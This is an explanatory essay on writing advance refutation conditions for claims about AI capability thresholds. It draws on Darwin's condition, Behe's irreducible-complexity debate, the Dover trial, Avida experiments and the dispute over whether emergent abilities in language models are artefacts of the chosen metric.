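# Stating in advance what would refute a claimed AI capability threshold

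## Darwin's condition and the AI claims it can be applied to

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which someone has promised to act or draw a conclusion. AI companies write thresholds into their safety policies. For example, a company might promise to add safeguards before it releases a model that can give real help with a cyberattack. Forecasters also use thresholds when they predict that models will gain a skill by a certain year, or only above a certain size. In both cases, someone has to test the model and decide from its score whether it has reached the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's researchers define a threshold at which misuse becomes possible, map it to a score on a set of tasks, and argue from a low score that the model needs no safeguards against that misuse.

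An argument like this is worth little if the people making it would have reached the same conclusion whatever the score. One way to guard against this is to write down, before the test, a refuting observation, meaning a result that would make the person who named it give up the claim. Scientists did this long before AI existed, and a well-known example comes from biology.

### Darwin's sentence

Charles Darwin devoted the sixth chapter of *Origin of Species* (first published in 1859) to difficulties with his theory that natural selection builds new forms by preserving small useful variations. Among the worst were what he called organs of extreme perfection, above all the eye. He granted that it seemed absurd to credit natural selection with an organ that adjusts its own focus. He answered by looking for a series of gradations, each useful to its owner, and found much of that series in living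 animals: clumps of pigment that only distinguish light from dark, hollows in the pigment layer of certain starfish where a clear jelly concentrates the light, the pigment-lined sac of the lancelet, and the many kinds of lens in fishes.

Right after discussing the eye, Darwin wrote that his theory would collapse if anyone could demonstrate a complex organ that "could not possibly have been formed by numerous, successive, slight modifications". He added that he knew of no such organ.

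Darwin's theory covers every complex organ, so a single exception would refute it, and Darwin said what kind would count. But the words "could not possibly" make such an exception very hard to establish. Failing to find an organ's earlier forms is not enough, because Darwin expected most intermediate forms to have died out and few to have left fossils. Showing that half the organ would be useless for its present function is not enough either, since that half may once have had a different function. Darwin believed, for example, that the lung began as a swim-bladder, an organ for floating. He also noted that some fish breathe with both gills and a swim-bladder, which means one organ can change while the other keeps the animal alive. An opponent has to rule out all these routes and any others that nobody has thought of yet. The biochemist Michael Behe later proposed as candidates what he called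 irreducibly complex systems, which stop working when they lose any one part.

Darwin gave a second condition in the same chapter. Proof that a structure in one species had formed exclusively for the good of another would, he wrote, "annihilate" his theory. Some writers thought the rattlesnake was such a case because they believed its rattle warned its prey. Darwin disputed the rattle's function, not its existence, and thought it much more probable that it alarmed the snake's enemies.

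An AI claim can take the same form as Darwin's, a general claim about how something comes about with an exception named in advance, but the analogy fails in two places. First, Darwin could not breed the missing ancestors, whereas an AI developer can train a model of intermediate size or test copies saved partway through training, so a missing intermediate is often just one that nobody has trained or tested. Second, natural selection needs every intermediate form to be useful to its owner, but AI training does not, since a developer can enlarge a model that is useless at some task and get one that is good at it. An ability that appears suddenly therefore counts against a forecast of smooth progress, but it does not threaten anyone's account of how training works in the way that Darwin's organ would have threatened natural selection.

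### Three claims about an ability

People who argue about AI thresholds make at least three different claims, and each has its own refuting observation.

A gradual claim is that an ability builds up through many small, measurable improvements. A jump with no measurable steps in between would refute it.

A threshold claim is that an ability is absent until models reach some scale, or until certain parts are in place (a memory, a search tool, a particular stage of training), and then appears. The claim would be refuted if models showed partial ability below the supposed threshold, or if the ability remained when a supposedly essential part was removed.

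A presence claim is a claim that a particular model can do a particular task. A score too low for a model with that ability counts against the claim. Denying a presence claim means making an absence claim, which a good enough score refutes.

An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose the task is to find and correct the one wrong entry in a set of company accounts. Testers have 200 sets of accounts and four models, each trained with ten times as much computation as the one before.

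| Model | Training computation (first model = 1) | Corrects the entry | Finds the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1% | 12% |
| B | 10 | 3% | 33% |
| C | 100 | 4% | 57% |
| D | 1,000 | 62% | 81% |

Before the test, one forecaster made a gradual claim, that no tenfold step would add more than 30 percentage points. Another made a threshold claim, that A, B and C would all stay under 5% and D would pass 50%. A third made a presence claim, that C could already do the task, meaning it would succeed on at least half of the accounts. Measured by corrections, the score rose 58 points from C to D, which refutes the gradual claim and matches the threshold claim's prediction. C's score of 4% also refutes the presence claim, although the same claim about D would have held.

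If the measure is how often each model finds the wrong entry, the largest step is 24 points. The gradual claim is then not refuted, and the threshold claim is in doubt, because C already found the wrong entry more than half the time. So the forecasters needed to settle both the measure and the spacing of the models before the run. If the testers later trained a model between C and D and it corrected 33% of the accounts, the condition about tenfold steps would still have failed, but a forecaster who had only said "no measurable intermediate" could point to the new model as an intermediate.

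### Refutation, blame and chance

The philosopher Karl Popper made advance commitment of this kind the mark of science, writing that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that he was struck by the contrast between Einstein's theory and those of the psychoanalysts Freud and Adler. Einstein's theory predicted that light would bend near heavy bodies and would have failed if light did not bend, while the psychoanalysts' theories seemed to him able to explain any behaviour.

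Popper's logic rests on an asymmetry. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. A claim that something exists can be proved by one example but is hard to refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns, where failing to see one in a particular place does not establish that there are none elsewhere. The claim that an AI model can do a task is of this kind. It means that there is some way of prompting and equipping the model with which it does the task, and no list of failures covers every way. A single clean success, however, refutes the claim that the model can't do it. Testers who want to show that a dangerous ability is absent are therefore trying to refute the kind of claim that is hardest to refute. Darwin's opponents are in a similar position. Anyone can check that an organ exists,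 but "no series of small steps leads to it" is a claim about every possible series. Testers can avoid this problem by narrowing the claim from "can do the task" to "does it at least half the time, with these tools and this much work on the prompts".

Even a narrow claim is not tested in isolation. The Duhem–Quine thesis is that a prediction usually depends on many assumptions at once, so when it fails, any of them may be at fault. In an AI test, the first thing to question is elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. C may have scored 4% because it cannot correct accounts, or because it lacked a spreadsheet, ran out of time, or gave right answers in a format that the scoring program rejected.

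Popper did not object to blaming an assumption for a failed prediction, provided that the excuse led to a new prediction that could itself fail. When Uranus strayed from the path calculated from Newton's laws, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, worked out where that planet had to be, and found Neptune there in 1846. Popper rejected ad hoc excuses, which lead to no new predictions. "Give C a spreadsheet and it will correct half the accounts" makes a new prediction, as the Neptune hypothesis did, and testers can check it in an afternoon. "Somebody may one day find a better prompt" can be said of any model that fails a test, so no test could refute a claim defended this way.

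Popper also accepted that checking has to end somewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared researchers to a jury: they decide, under agreed rules, to accept a report as fact, and a later hearing can overturn the decision. He also let scientists keep working with a refuted theory until they had a better one, though a company with a release date has less time to wait for a replacement.

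Chance also makes claims about AI abilities hard to refute, because most of them are about rates of success, and strictly speaking no result contradicts a rate. A model that succeeds half the time will still fail every task in about one of every million twenty-task tests. Data can refute such a claim only after the parties have agreed on a decision rule. Suppose they agree to reject the claim "succeeds at least half the time" if the model solves five or fewer of twenty tasks. A model whose true rate is exactly one half will do that badly about 2% of the time. This is a false refutation, the rejection of a true claim because of noise or a poor test. A model whose true rate is only 30% will solve six or more about 58% of the time, so the claim will stand even though it is false. This is a false survival, which happens when a test cannot expose a false claim or, as here, is too weak to do so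 reliably. With twenty tasks, moving the cut-off to make one error rarer makes the other more common, and reducing both requires a larger sample.

The two errors are seldom equally harmful. If the claim is that a model has a dangerous ability, a false refutation leads developers to release a dangerous model without safeguards, while a false survival leads them to add unnecessary safeguards. Anyone who writes a rule that treats the two errors alike is therefore making a choice about safety, even if they don't realize it.

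### How large a step counts as a jump

The gradual claim needs one more thing before anyone can refute it, which is a size for the jump. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied past technologies for clues about AI, worked out a general measure. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses a jump as the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived ahead of time. For a trend that rises in a straight line:

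$$D = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

Here $y$ is the level of the technology, $t$ the date and $r$ the earlier rate of progress per year. In the group's example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development then raised it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity $D$ is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of at least ten years as substantial and one of at least 100 years as large. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, $D$ is zero if a century passes without progress and then the whole century's expected progress comes at once.

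Choosing $r$ is harder than the arithmetic, because it requires deciding where the earlier trend began and whether it was a straight line or an exponential curve. If the four models in the accounts example came out a year apart, corrections rose from 1% to 4% over two years, or 1.5 points a year. On a straight line, the leap to 62% is a discontinuity of nearly 38 years. But 1% to 4% in two years is also a doubling every year, and on that curve D arrived only about three years early, short of the ten-year mark. AI Impacts leans towards exponential curves in doubtful cases, so by its conventions the 58-point leap would probably not count as a discontinuity.

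The same thing happens with real data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) puts the steamship *Great Eastern* around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster. To guard against this, the researchers also judged whether each jump clearly departed from a well-established trend, and called those that did "robust". They acknowledged that this judgement was subjective.

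They looked at 38 trends and found at least one substantial discontinuity in 20 of them. Only ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons were some 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, though not clearly ahead in cost-effectiveness. The two AI cases were the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, the neural network whose image-recognition results in 2012 did much to start the present era of AI. Neither showed a jump of as much as ten years, and the AlexNet comparison used only two earlier years of competition data. The group picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it offers its rates as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur overall.

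### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Shah and colleagues use that history as one support for approximate continuity, an assumption on which much of their safety plan depends. They argue that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They need this assumption because they want to test safety measures on each generation of models and fix what fails before the next one arrives. The assumption does not cover calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, the inputs themselves may increase sharply, and capabilities could then leap in a short time while still following the trend relative to research effort.

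They accept some surprises, provided that no model goes from complete inability to reliable success in one step, surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable resources, and each stays within a narrow skill.

They first argue that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard. Such fields divide into many smaller problems, and after a breakthrough on one, further progress soon depends on the others. They then turn to broad benchmarks, which average over many tasks. One study they cite predicted such scores across a tenfold increase in computation, but with errors of up to 20 percentage points, which could hide a fairly large unexpected jump. Another predicted the average error over 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computation.

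Progress on single tasks is less orderly. Researchers have reported many emergent abilities, meaning ones absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, though Shah and colleagues suspect that the choice of metric explains a good part of them. Most of the reported jumps are under 50 points. The team found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90%, including GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a task its designers had chosen to trip up language models. Both of these jumps came with an increase in training computation of roughly ten times or more, which is a bigger step than developers usually take. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are also several generations old as of late 2026, so these cases are weak evidence about how today's models improve.

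The objection they find most compelling is that many new abilities may emerge together once a model's reasoning reaches a certain level of coherence. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user has a model write out its reasoning before it answers, is a partial precedent because it begins to help only above a certain scale. They reply that this threshold is just the point at which the new technique overtakes the old one, and that average performance with chain of thought rises smoothly. They add that discontinuous progress is rare in other fields even though thresholds are common. This is a reasonable argument about averages, but it is weaker for a single dangerous ability, because an average over many tasks can rise steadily while one of them improves suddenly. They do not claim to have ruled out jumps, and they also worry about elicitation. Most studies hold the software around a model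 fixed, and if outsiders discovered a much better technique, models already in public use could improve overnight.

This does not yet fully specify a refuting observation, because "one step" has no fixed size and "rare" and "narrow" have no numbers. Research effort is also hard to measure once machines supply part of it. If someone estimated the effort from the progress it produced, all progress would fit the trend by construction, and nothing could count as a jump. A refutable version might be that no model trained with less than three times its predecessor's computation will score over 90% on more than two of fifty named tasks on which its predecessor scored under 10%.

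### The parts of a complete condition

Darwin's sentence supplies a claim, a kind of exception and a consequence. He had no measure of a "slight" modification, no deadline and nobody appointed to rule on disputed organs, and a theory meant to last could do without them. A company deciding about a release cannot. A complete condition for an AI claim has eight parts:

- The claim, in words that show whether it is a gradual, a threshold or a presence claim.
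- The system and the elicitation: which model, with which tools, how many attempts and how much work on prompts. This part also limits the excuses that anyone may offer afterwards.
- The measure, down to whether partial success earns credit.
- The cut-off, a number on that measure.
- The margin for noise, which means the number of tasks and the rates of false refutation and false survival that the parties will put up with.
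- The date by which the test must have run. A forecast without one can survive simply by waiting.
- The judge who rules on broken tools, disputed answers and requests for a second run, preferably someone with no stake in the verdict.
- What follows: who gives up which claim, or takes which action, if the result falls on the wrong side.

In the accounts example, the developer could claim that Model C, given a spreadsheet and two days of work on its prompts, corrects at least half of all accounts of this type. Testers would draw 200 sets of accounts that C has never seen, and an outside accountant would mark the results by 1 March, giving no credit for finding a wrong entry without correcting it. If C corrected fewer than 84 sets, the developer would withdraw the claim and stop selling C for bookkeeping. A model whose true success rate is 50% would fall below 84 in about one in a hundred such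 tests, and one whose true rate is 30% would almost never reach it. The developer could ask for one repeat, but only after naming the fault in the first run and predicting the new score.

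## Irreducible complexity in biology and the tests proposed for it

Darwin knew of no organ that met his condition. In 1996 Michael Behe, a biochemist at Lehigh University, proposed some candidates in his book *Darwin's Black Box*. Behe accepted that living things descend from common ancestors, but he argued that natural selection was unlikely to have built certain molecular systems inside cells and that an intelligent designer explained them better. Biologists have overwhelmingly rejected the argument. The case is still instructive because Behe tried to meet a condition that Darwin had stated in advance, and later stated one of his own.

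### Behe's definition and examples

Behe called a system irreducibly complex if it has "several well-matched, interacting parts that contribute to the basic function" and effectively stops working when any one of them is missing. His everyday example was a mousetrap with a platform, a spring, a hammer, a catch and a holding bar. Behe points out in *The Modern Intelligent Design Hypothesis* that a trap without its spring catches no mice, rather than half as many as before.

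Behe's best-known biological example is the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that some bacteria use to swim. A flow of acid into the cell powers a motor, the motor turns a drive shaft, and a hook connects the shaft to a long propeller. The flagellum contains about forty kinds of protein, and removing almost any one of them stops it from turning or from forming at all. He also pointed to blood clotting, in which proteins activate one another in sequence until the last forms the clot. Mice without fibrinogen, the raw material of the clot, cannot stop bleeding.

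In Natural History (2002), Behe wrote that Darwin had set the standard for judging irreducibly complex systems. Behe did not claim to have fully met it. He complained that Darwin had left his opponents to prove a negative, and asked instead what might at least potentially meet the standard. He argued that natural selection cannot build an irreducibly complex system directly, by improving something that already does the same job in the same way, because the system cannot do that job with a part missing. Such a system could still evolve indirectly, from ancestors that did something else, but Behe thinks this becomes much less likely as the number of interacting parts grows.

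*Reply to My Critics* (Behe, 2001) therefore calls the argument probabilistic, which weakens Darwin's "could not possibly" to "very probably did not". Behe has not calculated the probability. When a lawyer asked him about this in court in 2005, he said he relied on his experience as a biochemist, according to the transcript on TalkOrigins, an online archive about the evolution dispute.

### Why a part can be essential now but not at the start

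Behe's definition describes a finished system, while Darwin's condition concerns the system's history. An invented example of a system with two parts, A and B, shows how a system can meet one without meeting the other. Its scores measure how well the system does its job.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Early form of A, alone | 2 |
| Early form of A, with B | 5 |
| Late form of A, with B | 8 |
| Late form of A, alone | 0 |
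| B, alone | 0 |

Part A starts out doing the job badly. Part B then appears and helps. A can now change into a form that works better but depends on B. Each change is small and improves the system, yet the final system fails if it loses either part. Removing B from the final system does not recreate the ancestor, because A has changed.

The geneticist H. Allen Orr made this argument against Behe in the 1990s and credited it to H. J. Muller, who worked on the problem early in the twentieth century. Orr's example was the lung. Air bladders that could take in oxygen were at first only an advantage, letting animals explore dry land. Lungs became essential as the limbs and habits of those animals' descendants changed to suit life on land.

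A part can also have done a different job before it joined the system. Biologists call this exaptation or co-option, and Darwin gave the swim-bladder as an early example. Two small bones in the mammalian middle ear were once part of the jaw. The flagellum has proteins closely related to those of the type III secretory system, which some bacteria use to inject proteins into other cells. A set of parts that could not have propelled a bacterium might therefore have been useful in another way. For clotting, lecture slides from the University of Utah cite the sea squirt, which has no clotting system but has a protein resembling fibrinogen.

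A system that evolved gradually can also look irreducibly complex if it has since lost parts that its earlier stages depended on. Similarly, builders support an unfinished arch with scaffolding and remove it once the last stone is in, so the finished arch looks as if it could not have been built one stone at a time.

Behe replied that he had meant single molecular systems, not whole organs such as lungs, but he conceded that Orr had found an ambiguity and revised his definition to require that a system be "necessarily composed" of several parts. He argued that a flagellum needs at least a paddle, a rotor and a motor, so no single part could have done the flagellum's job at the start, even badly. This rules out Orr's route for those three parts, but it does not exclude earlier parts that had other functions. The revision also weakens the argument from the flagellum's large number of proteins,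 because swimming requires three components, and many of the forty proteins could have been added later as improvements and then become essential.

Behe also admitted a defect in his definition: it is about removing parts from a working system, whereas evolution has to bring parts together. He hoped to fix this in later work, but told the court four years later that he had not done so because he did not think it was serious enough.

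### Possible routes and demonstrated routes

Behe's main answer to co-option is that describing a possible route does not demonstrate it. He testified that saying one part came from another does not explain how mutation and selection turned the first into the second. Researchers had not settled whether the flagellum came before the secretory system, after it, or from a common ancestor. He was right that similarity between proteins is evidence of shared ancestry but does not by itself show what drove each change.

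How much evidence someone needs depends on what they claim. A biologist who says that the flagellum evolved in particular steps needs evidence for those steps, but one who is only answering the claim that no gradual route is plausible can point to kinds of route that the claim leaves out. The University of Utah course page *Irreducible Complexity* leaves open the possibility that some organs cannot evolve in small useful steps. Nobody knows how to recognise such an organ, however, because showing that it fails when a part is removed is not enough.

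Behe argued that design was open to refutation and Darwinism was not. He wrote that a single counterexample would refute the claim that "no unintelligent process could produce this system", while no number of failures would refute the claim that "some unintelligent process could". The logic is sound, and it is the asymmetry that Popper described.

However, biologists do not have to defend such a loose claim. *Falsifia-behe-lity*, by Glenn Branch of the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), a US group that defends the teaching of evolution, cites a more specific hypothesis. In 2006, Mark Pallen and Nicholas Matzke proposed that the flagellum arose when a secretion system merged with a filament, a motor derived from an ion channel, and a sensing apparatus. If any of these components turned out to be younger than the flagellum, the hypothesis would be false. Branch adds that even if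 no unintelligent process could have made the flagellum, it would not follow that an intelligent one did. Behe did not stick to his view of Darwinism either. NCSE also notes that in 2007 he announced that Darwinism's most basic prediction had been falsified.

### Ten thousand generations

Behe named a result that would make him give up his claim. A scientist could take a bacterial species without a flagellum, put it under selection for movement, grow it for ten thousand generations, and see whether a flagellum "or any equally complex system" appeared. If it did, he wrote, his claims would be "neatly disproven". The biologist Jerry Coyne had predicted that a design advocate whose example was refuted would simply move to another. Behe ruled out that move, answering that if selection could produce the flagellum, it would be foolish of him to insist that clotting, with only about twenty proteins,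 needed a designer.

Critics objected to the scale of the test. In cross-examination, Behe agreed that the experiment would take about two years and said it would involve at most 10<sup>12</sup> bacteria. He estimated that about 10<sup>40</sup> bacteria had lived in nature, over billions of years and under pressures that no laboratory could fully reproduce. The opposing lawyer compared the test to asking a palaeontologist to grow a bird's wing in a laboratory.

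A success would refute Behe's claim, but a failure would be weak evidence for it, because his own figures imply that the experiment would almost certainly fail even if the claim were false. If the flagellum evolved naturally once, and each of those 10<sup>40</sup> bacteria had the same chance of starting it, an experiment with 10<sup>12</sup> bacteria would succeed about once in 10<sup>28</sup> attempts. A well-chosen strain and strong selection would improve the odds, but even a trillionfold improvement would leave them at one in 10<sup>16</sup>.

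Behe replied that large claims need large tests, as in physics, but that biologists would not need to grow a whole flagellum. If something simpler evolved in a reasonable time, he said, they might be able to extrapolate from it. Nobody had run the flagellum test, and Behe did not plan to because he thought it unlikely to succeed.

He did think that one biologist, Barry Hall, had tried something similar. In the 1970s Hall deleted the gene for an enzyme that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar lactose. Some of the bacteria regained the ability through mutations affecting another enzyme. In 1999 the cell biologist Kenneth Miller proposed wiping out a system of many parts and seeing whether evolution replaced it, as a "true acid test" of evolution. Miller then said that Hall's bacteria had already passed this test.

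Behe objected that Hall had deleted only one part, that the replacement enzyme could already digest a little lactose, and that Hall had added a chemical the bacteria needed to take in lactose. These are good reasons to deny that the bacteria passed Miller's test. But Behe also told the court that Hall's work was a test that design had survived. Miller had announced his condition long after Hall published the results, and Behe had not said beforehand what he would accept from such an experiment, so each man could claim that the same results supported his position.

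### What the judge decided in Dover

Behe gave this testimony in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, in which parents sued a Pennsylvania school district over its policy of telling biology students about intelligent design. In December 2005 Judge John E. Jones ruled that intelligent design is not science and that the policy was unconstitutional because it endorsed a religious view.

Jones treated irreducible complexity and design as separate claims. He found irreducible complexity testable because it is an argument against evolution that scientists can refute by finding useful intermediate structures. Refuting or confirming it would not test whether a designer exists. Even Scott Minnich, a microbiologist who testified for the school district, conceded that growing a flagellum would test evolution, not design.

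Jones concluded that published research had already refuted Behe's claim. He cited the secretory system, studies of the immune system, and animals whose blood clots without the full human set of proteins. Dolphins and whales lack one of these proteins, and puffer fish lack three. He wrote that design advocates demanded a "scientifically unreasonable burden of proof" from evolution. Behe had once said science would never explain how the immune system evolved. When lawyers showed him 58 papers and nine books on the subject, he answered that they were not good enough.

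The judge suspected that Behe had redefined the blood-clotting system to avoid the evidence from animals. The transcript somewhat weakens that suspicion. Clotting can start through either of two branches, and puffer fish lack one of them. Behe's 1996 book had already limited the argument to the proteins after the branches join, so he did not invent that limit for the trial. But when the lawyer asked whether the four proteins named in the book made up the irreducible system, Behe said that they were necessary but not sufficient. He never gave a full list of the parts, so critics had no definite system to test.

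The court record is useful mainly because Behe had to explain under oath what his test would involve and what it would prove. A court cannot settle a question in biology, and this case was about religion in schools.

### Evolving a complex function in a computer

Two years before the trial, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues had avoided the problem of scale in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* by studying evolution in software. Their co-author Robert Pennock was the philosopher whose criticism had led Behe to admit the unrepaired defect in his definition. Their program, Avida, contains "digital organisms", short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors. They compete for processing time, so those that copy faster leave more descendants.

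Each population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that was 50 instructions long and could only reproduce. Organisms could gain extra processing time by evolving any of nine logic functions. The simplest doubled an organism's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks every position where they match. An organism has to build EQU from at least five uses of a basic operation called NAND, and it gets no reward if even one digit of the result is wrong. Each run lasted 15,873 generations of the ancestor, somewhat longer than Behe's proposed experiment.

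| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler eight | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations covered every way of leaving out one or two of the simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once in each case, so no single stepping stone was essential. EQU evolved in none of the 50 populations without stepping stones, which suggests that some were needed but does not prove it. If the true rate were one population in twenty, all fifty would still fail about 8% of the time. But if stepping stones made no difference, a gap as large as 23 to 0 would occur less than once in 200 million such comparisons. The populations without stepping stones also produced more genetic variants on average, so a shortage of variants does not explain their failure.

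Because the software keeps a complete record, Lenski and colleagues could examine every ancestor. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared through a single mutation, in an organism with 60 instructions. When they disabled the instructions one at a time, they found that 35 were essential to EQU. That organism fits Behe's 1996 definition, and probably his stricter wording too, since nothing can perform EQU with fewer than five NAND operations. Yet 22 of the 35 instructions also served simpler functions, and nearly all the mutations that EQU needed had occurred earlier. One of them, which occurred one step before EQU, had more than halved the organism's fitness. When the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared.

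The results refute the general claim that a system cannot arise through small changes if every part of it is essential. They also show how an ability can appear in one step after a long build-up that a test of that ability alone would miss.

It is harder to say whether the Avida experiments reveal much about cells. The researchers acknowledged that digital organisms differ from living ones in their genes, metabolism and surroundings. They also anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful stepping stones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such stepping stones, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it leaves open whether the flagellum had stepping stones. A mutation in Avida also usually swaps one ready-made instruction for another, while a new protein has to fold properly and bind to its neighbours.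 Behe argued that indirect routes were improbable partly because it is difficult to make proteins work together.

Evidence from living bacteria bears more directly on the question, though it concerns a simpler change. Lenski also founded a long-running experiment with *E. coli*, in which one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate. The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) explains that this ability depended on earlier mutations, probably neutral, that had changed the population's genetic background, rather than on several mutations happening to appear together.

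### Writing a condition that both sides can use

Behe's proposal had a time limit and a consequence that he accepted, but he did not specify how to measure whether a new system was "equally complex", how many cultures to grow, or who would judge the result. In *The Argument from Biological Complexity*, Behe (2021) still describes his argument as "formally falsifiable". He says that no known unintelligent process, examined "in sufficient detail", can arrange parts for a purpose. Until he says how much detail is sufficient, his critics cannot know what they would have to produce.

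A better condition would begin with a fixed definition that lists the parts and the function and specifies whether an ancestor that did a different job counts as an intermediate. The two sides could then choose a manageable experiment. For example, a laboratory could delete two named parts of a bacterial system, grow fifty cultures for two years without adding chemicals to help them, and count how many regained the function. Before the experiment, each side would write down how many successes it expected. If evolutionary biologists also expected none, a failure could not count against them, and the laboratory should choose an easier system.

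The definition matters just as much when the system is an AI agent. If an agent's score drops to zero when testers remove its search tool, they have learned that the agent currently needs it. To find out whether the ability appeared all at once, they would have to test earlier models, including on simpler tasks that use some of the same skills.

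## Sudden abilities in language models and the choice of metric

Developers usually train language models in families, with much the same design at several sizes, so researchers can test whether smaller models share a large model's abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes dozens of cases in which the smaller models seemed unable to do the task at all. The paper calls such abilities emergent and concludes that nobody could predict them just by extending the trend in the smaller models' performance. This is the best-known threshold claim about language models, and much of the dispute over it concerns how to score the answers.

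### The evidence for sudden abilities

Wei and colleagues describe a typical curve on which the score stays near the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs well above it. One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero. The score jumped at 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in a model that took about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations to train. For Google's LaMDA family, the jump came at 68 billion parameters and 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

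Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when it saw only one worked example. Its developers wondered whether the model's basic design was the cause and suggested training a model with a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, with about eight times as much computation.

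Wei and colleagues recognized that the model size at which an ability appears can vary. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. A threshold claim that names a size therefore has to name the model family too, or a smaller, better-trained model from another family will refute it.

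They also considered whether the scoring was responsible. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they checked whether cross-entropy loss fell with size among the models that scored no better than chance. This loss is low when a model gives the right answer a high probability, so it can fall while every answer is still wrong. They wrote that a flat loss would mean the small models got no better at the task, while a falling loss would mean they were improving in a way the usual score didn't show. The loss fell on all six tasks.

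They went on calling the tasks emergent because they could not predict from the falling loss when the score would rise. They had set out two possible results in advance, but neither would have made them drop the label. They did have other evidence for it. On three tasks with written answers, the jump remained under measures that give partial credit. Many other jumps were on multiple-choice questions, where small errors cannot add up over a long answer.

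### How exact match turns a slope into a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the metric. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the testers give credit only if all $L$ tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the model's score is:

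$$\text{exact match} = p^{L}$$

For answers ten tokens long, four models might compare as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The gain in correct tokens shrinks down the table from 3 to 1 to 0.5, while the gain in correct whole answers grows from 11 percentage points to 24 and then 25. Someone who saw only the last column might think the first model had learned nothing, though it gets half of its tokens right.

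A small test makes this mistake more likely. The first model gets about one answer in 1,000 entirely right, so on a 100-question test it scores zero about nine times in ten. Testers would need a little over 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one entirely right answer.

The formula also limits how large a jump the metric can create. Schaeffer and colleagues assume, for illustration, that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. Since $p$ equals $e^{-\text{loss}}$, halving the loss on every token turns the exact-match score into its square root, however long the answer is. A score of 1% becomes 10%, and 25% becomes 50%, which is the largest possible gain at 25 points. If the score rose by 60 points when the loss only halved, this explanation would fail. The limit applies to a model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The score can jump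 further for a model that always gives its most likely token, because its answer changes as soon as the right token becomes the most likely one.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested three predictions, any of which could have failed, on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would need correcting, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more questions, even the smallest model got more answers entirely right than expected by chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers grew longer, consistent with the formula.

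They also made abilities seem sudden on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the error shrank smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in larger networks.

Their survey of published results is weaker evidence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed for BIG-Bench appeared under just two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the model puts the most probability on the right option. To interpret that share, we also need to know how many of the tasks without jumps used the same two measures.

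Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of independent errors is false. A model that got half its answers completely right and the rest completely wrong could have half its tokens right, but it would score 50% on exact match rather than the 0.1% expected from independent errors. Their formula still matched the GPT-3 results reasonably well, but it may not fit a task where a model's answers tend to be either entirely right or entirely wrong.

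The paper claims only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and says language models may still have emergent ones. In an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Schaeffer went further and said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". A single jump that remained under a better metric would refute Schaeffer's general claim but not the paper's.

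### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found evidence against the general claim. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They compared the models by pre-training loss (the average error in predicting the next token of the training text) rather than by size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of size.

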